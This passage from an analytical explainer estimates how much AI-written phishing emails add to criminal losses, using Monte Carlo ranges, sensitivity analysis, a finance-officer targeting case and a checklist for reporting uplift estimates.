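| AI's effect on the share of clicks that end in a loss | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 2 | Assumed |

The number of emails could fall because a personalised email costs four times as much as a template, or rise because varied wording gets past filters. The share of clicks that end in a loss could also rise or fall. The estimate assumes that AI doesn't change the loss per victim.

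Multiplying the central values gives:

- Without AI: 100,000 × 2 × 6% × 1.5% × $1,100 = $198,000, from 180 victims
- With AI: $198,000 × 1.8 ≈ $356,000, from 324 victims
- Uplift: about $158,000

The phishing losses reported to the FBI in 2025 offer a rough check on the estimate. They come to about $64,000 per 100,000 Americans, and the estimated figure with AI is more than five times as high. The FBI's figure is incomplete, but the estimate's central values may well be too high.

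For the Monte Carlo calculation, let each low and high value mark the ends of a 90% range, and let each factor follow a lognormal distribution, in which doubling the central value is as likely as halving it. With enough draws, the results settle at about these values:

| | Median | Average | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $198,000 | $810,000 | $12,000 to $3.1 million |
| With AI | $356,000 | $1.86 million | $18,000 to $7.1 million |
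| Uplift | $106,000 | $1.05 million | −$150,000 to $4.2 million |

Marginal uplift compares average harm, so the estimate is the average across the draws, $1.05 million. This is almost seven times the estimate from the central values because a few draws combine several high values. AI reduces the harm in about one draw in five.

Each draw has to use the same values for loss per victim and the other shared factors with and without AI. If the program drew them separately, a draw might compare small thefts without AI to large ones with it, and that difference in size would have nothing to do with AI.

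The calculation also treats the factors as independent, which probably makes the top of the range too high. A very good template probably leaves less room for AI to improve on it, yet some draws combine an 18% click rate for the template with a 3.2-fold improvement from AI. Those draws imply that 58% of people click, more than five times the rate for AI-written emails in the German trial.

### Which factor drives the spread

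A sensitivity analysis shows how much each uncertain factor matters. In the simplest version, one factor moves from its low to its high value while the others stay at their central values:

| Factor | Uplift at low value | Uplift at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks that end in a loss | $32,000 | $792,000 |
| Emails that reach each person | $40,000 | $634,000 |
| Loss per victim | $40,000 | $634,000 |
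| AI's effect on emails that arrive | −$20,000 | $515,000 |
| AI's effect on the share of clicks that end in a loss | −$20,000 | $515,000 |
| AI's effect on the click rate | $0 | $436,000 |
| Click rate for the template | $53,000 | $475,000 |

The conversion rate contributes most to the spread in this estimate, and the two click-rate factors, which phishing trials measure, contribute least. Good data from a bank on what happens after the click would therefore narrow the estimate more than another large phishing trial would.

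Different factors determine the size of the uplift and whether it is positive. If conversion were five times as high, the uplift would be five times as large, but AI would still add harm. To know whether AI adds harm at all, researchers need to measure its effects on delivery and on what happens after the click.

SaferAI used a related method to estimate how much of a rise in damage came from each of the four factors. No single factor mattered most across its nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. In the simulated experts' answers, a lack of infrastructure and the risk of getting caught would hold attackers back. This is a reason to doubt that cheap messages alone will multiply the number of attacks.

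### A short list of valuable targets

Now suppose a gang has a skilled writer and a list of 200 finance officers, and targets each officer once a year. The click rates are those from the German trial: 24.2% for the human writer and 10.4% for AI. The conversion rate is again 1.5%, though here it is an assumption. The loss is $123,000, the FBI's average for business email compromise.

- Human writer: 200 × 24.2% × 1.5% × $123,000 ≈ $89,000
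- AI: 200 × 10.4% × 1.5% × $123,000 ≈ $38,000

Replacing the writer with AI reduces expected harm by about $51,000 a year. The gang can't make up for the lower click rate by targeting more people, because the list has only 200. The 90% range for the reduction is about $5,000 to $500,000, based on a conversion rate between 0.3% and 7.5%, a loss between $25,000 and $615,000, and the trial's margin of error for the gap in click rates.

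A gang that knew this would keep its writer, and the uplift would be zero. A gang without a writer would send a template if it didn't have AI, so AI would add about $17,000. The targets and the AI are the same in all these cases, so an estimate with no stated counterfactual could be a fall, no change or a rise.

These ranges describe uncertainty about the yearly average, but the number of thefts in any one year also varies by chance. Even if every central value were right, the human writer would average only 0.73 successful thefts a year and would have none in nearly half of all years. A year with no thefts would therefore be little evidence about whether the estimate was wrong.

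### What a report of uplift must state

Readers can check an estimate, or replace a number they disagree with, only if the report gives these ten items. The right-hand column gives them for the 100,000 employees.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Criminals who want money and have no skilled writer |
| Counterfactual | The same criminals sending a template, without AI |
| Model and date | Small open models, in a trial presented in August 2026 |
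| Human baseline | Two templates: a human-written password reset, and an AI-written survey invitation that a person could also have thought of |
| Lures | One text per template, and a different email for each person from the AI |
| Outcome | Money lost by victims, calculated from clicks |
| Denominator | Emails delivered |
| Costs | About 1 cent per template email and 4 cents per AI email |
| Volume limits | 0.5 to 8 emails reach each person per year, and AI at most doubles this |
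| Interval | 90% range from −$150,000 to $4.2 million |

The estimate is sensitive to the choice of human baseline. If the AI were compared with the password reset alone, its advantage in clicks would be 2.1 instead of 1.8, and the central uplift would rise from $158,000 to about $218,000 with the other values unchanged.

### When an estimate expires

Forecasts about AI phishing have quickly become outdated. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 analysis in which AI matched human experts, at a 30% click rate, only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. Two years later, AI matched an expert-written email at a 54% click rate in the 101-person trial, although the trial was a weak test of expert skill.

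SaferAI designed its risk models so that users can update them by entering a new benchmark score. It treated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the "state of the art" on Cybench, and a coding agent using OpenAI's o3 as the "state of the art" on BountyBench. Newer models have overtaken both. A new score helps only while the benchmark still has tasks that models can't solve. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that models are solving a growing share of established hacking benchmarks, which makes it harder to judge the real-world risk from the strongest models.

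Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables where the probabilities for one variable can depend on the values of others. They sketch one for phishing, with variables such as how believable the lure is and how often defences detect an attack. When a new trial changes one number, software can recalculate everything that depends on it. Analysts can also use a network to work backwards from a bad outcome to its likely causes.

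An estimate should come with a list of the results that would overturn it, because it could become wrong before a fixed expiry date. For the finance officers, an AI click rate above the human writer's 24.2% would overturn it. At 30%, replacing the writer with AI would add about $21,000 of harm a year instead of removing $51,000. For the 100,000 employees, better AI would change the size of the central estimate but not its direction. If the AI's advantage over the template rose from 1.8 to 2.5, the central uplift would nearly double to $297,000.

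New defences or a change in criminals' habits can also make an estimate outdated. If the employer starts requiring a physical security key to log in, the old conversion rate no longer applies, even if the AI is the same.

### Deciding when the range is wide

The range for the 100,000 employees includes both a reduction in harm and an increase of several million dollars. Murray and colleagues favour stating the probability of exceeding a given amount, which is easier to use than a range. In this example, there is about a 17% chance that AI adds more than $1 million a year.

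Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and would halve AI's effect on losses. It would pay for itself in only about three draws in ten, but on average it would save about $525,000, half the mean uplift. An organisation that can absorb the loss if the safeguard doesn't pay for itself should buy it. Someone who looked only at the median uplift of $106,000 would turn it down, because half of that is less than the safeguard costs.

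A better measurement could change that decision. If fewer than about 0.9% of clicks ended in a loss, the safeguard would cost more than it saved on average. A bank could check this in its own records, which would be worth paying for if the check cost much less than running the safeguard for a year.

How long to wait for better data depends on whether the decision can be reversed. An employer can buy the safeguard now and cancel it next year. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the rules when fraud appears, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. So when the estimate's range includes large harm, the case for measuring before release is much stronger for open-weight models.
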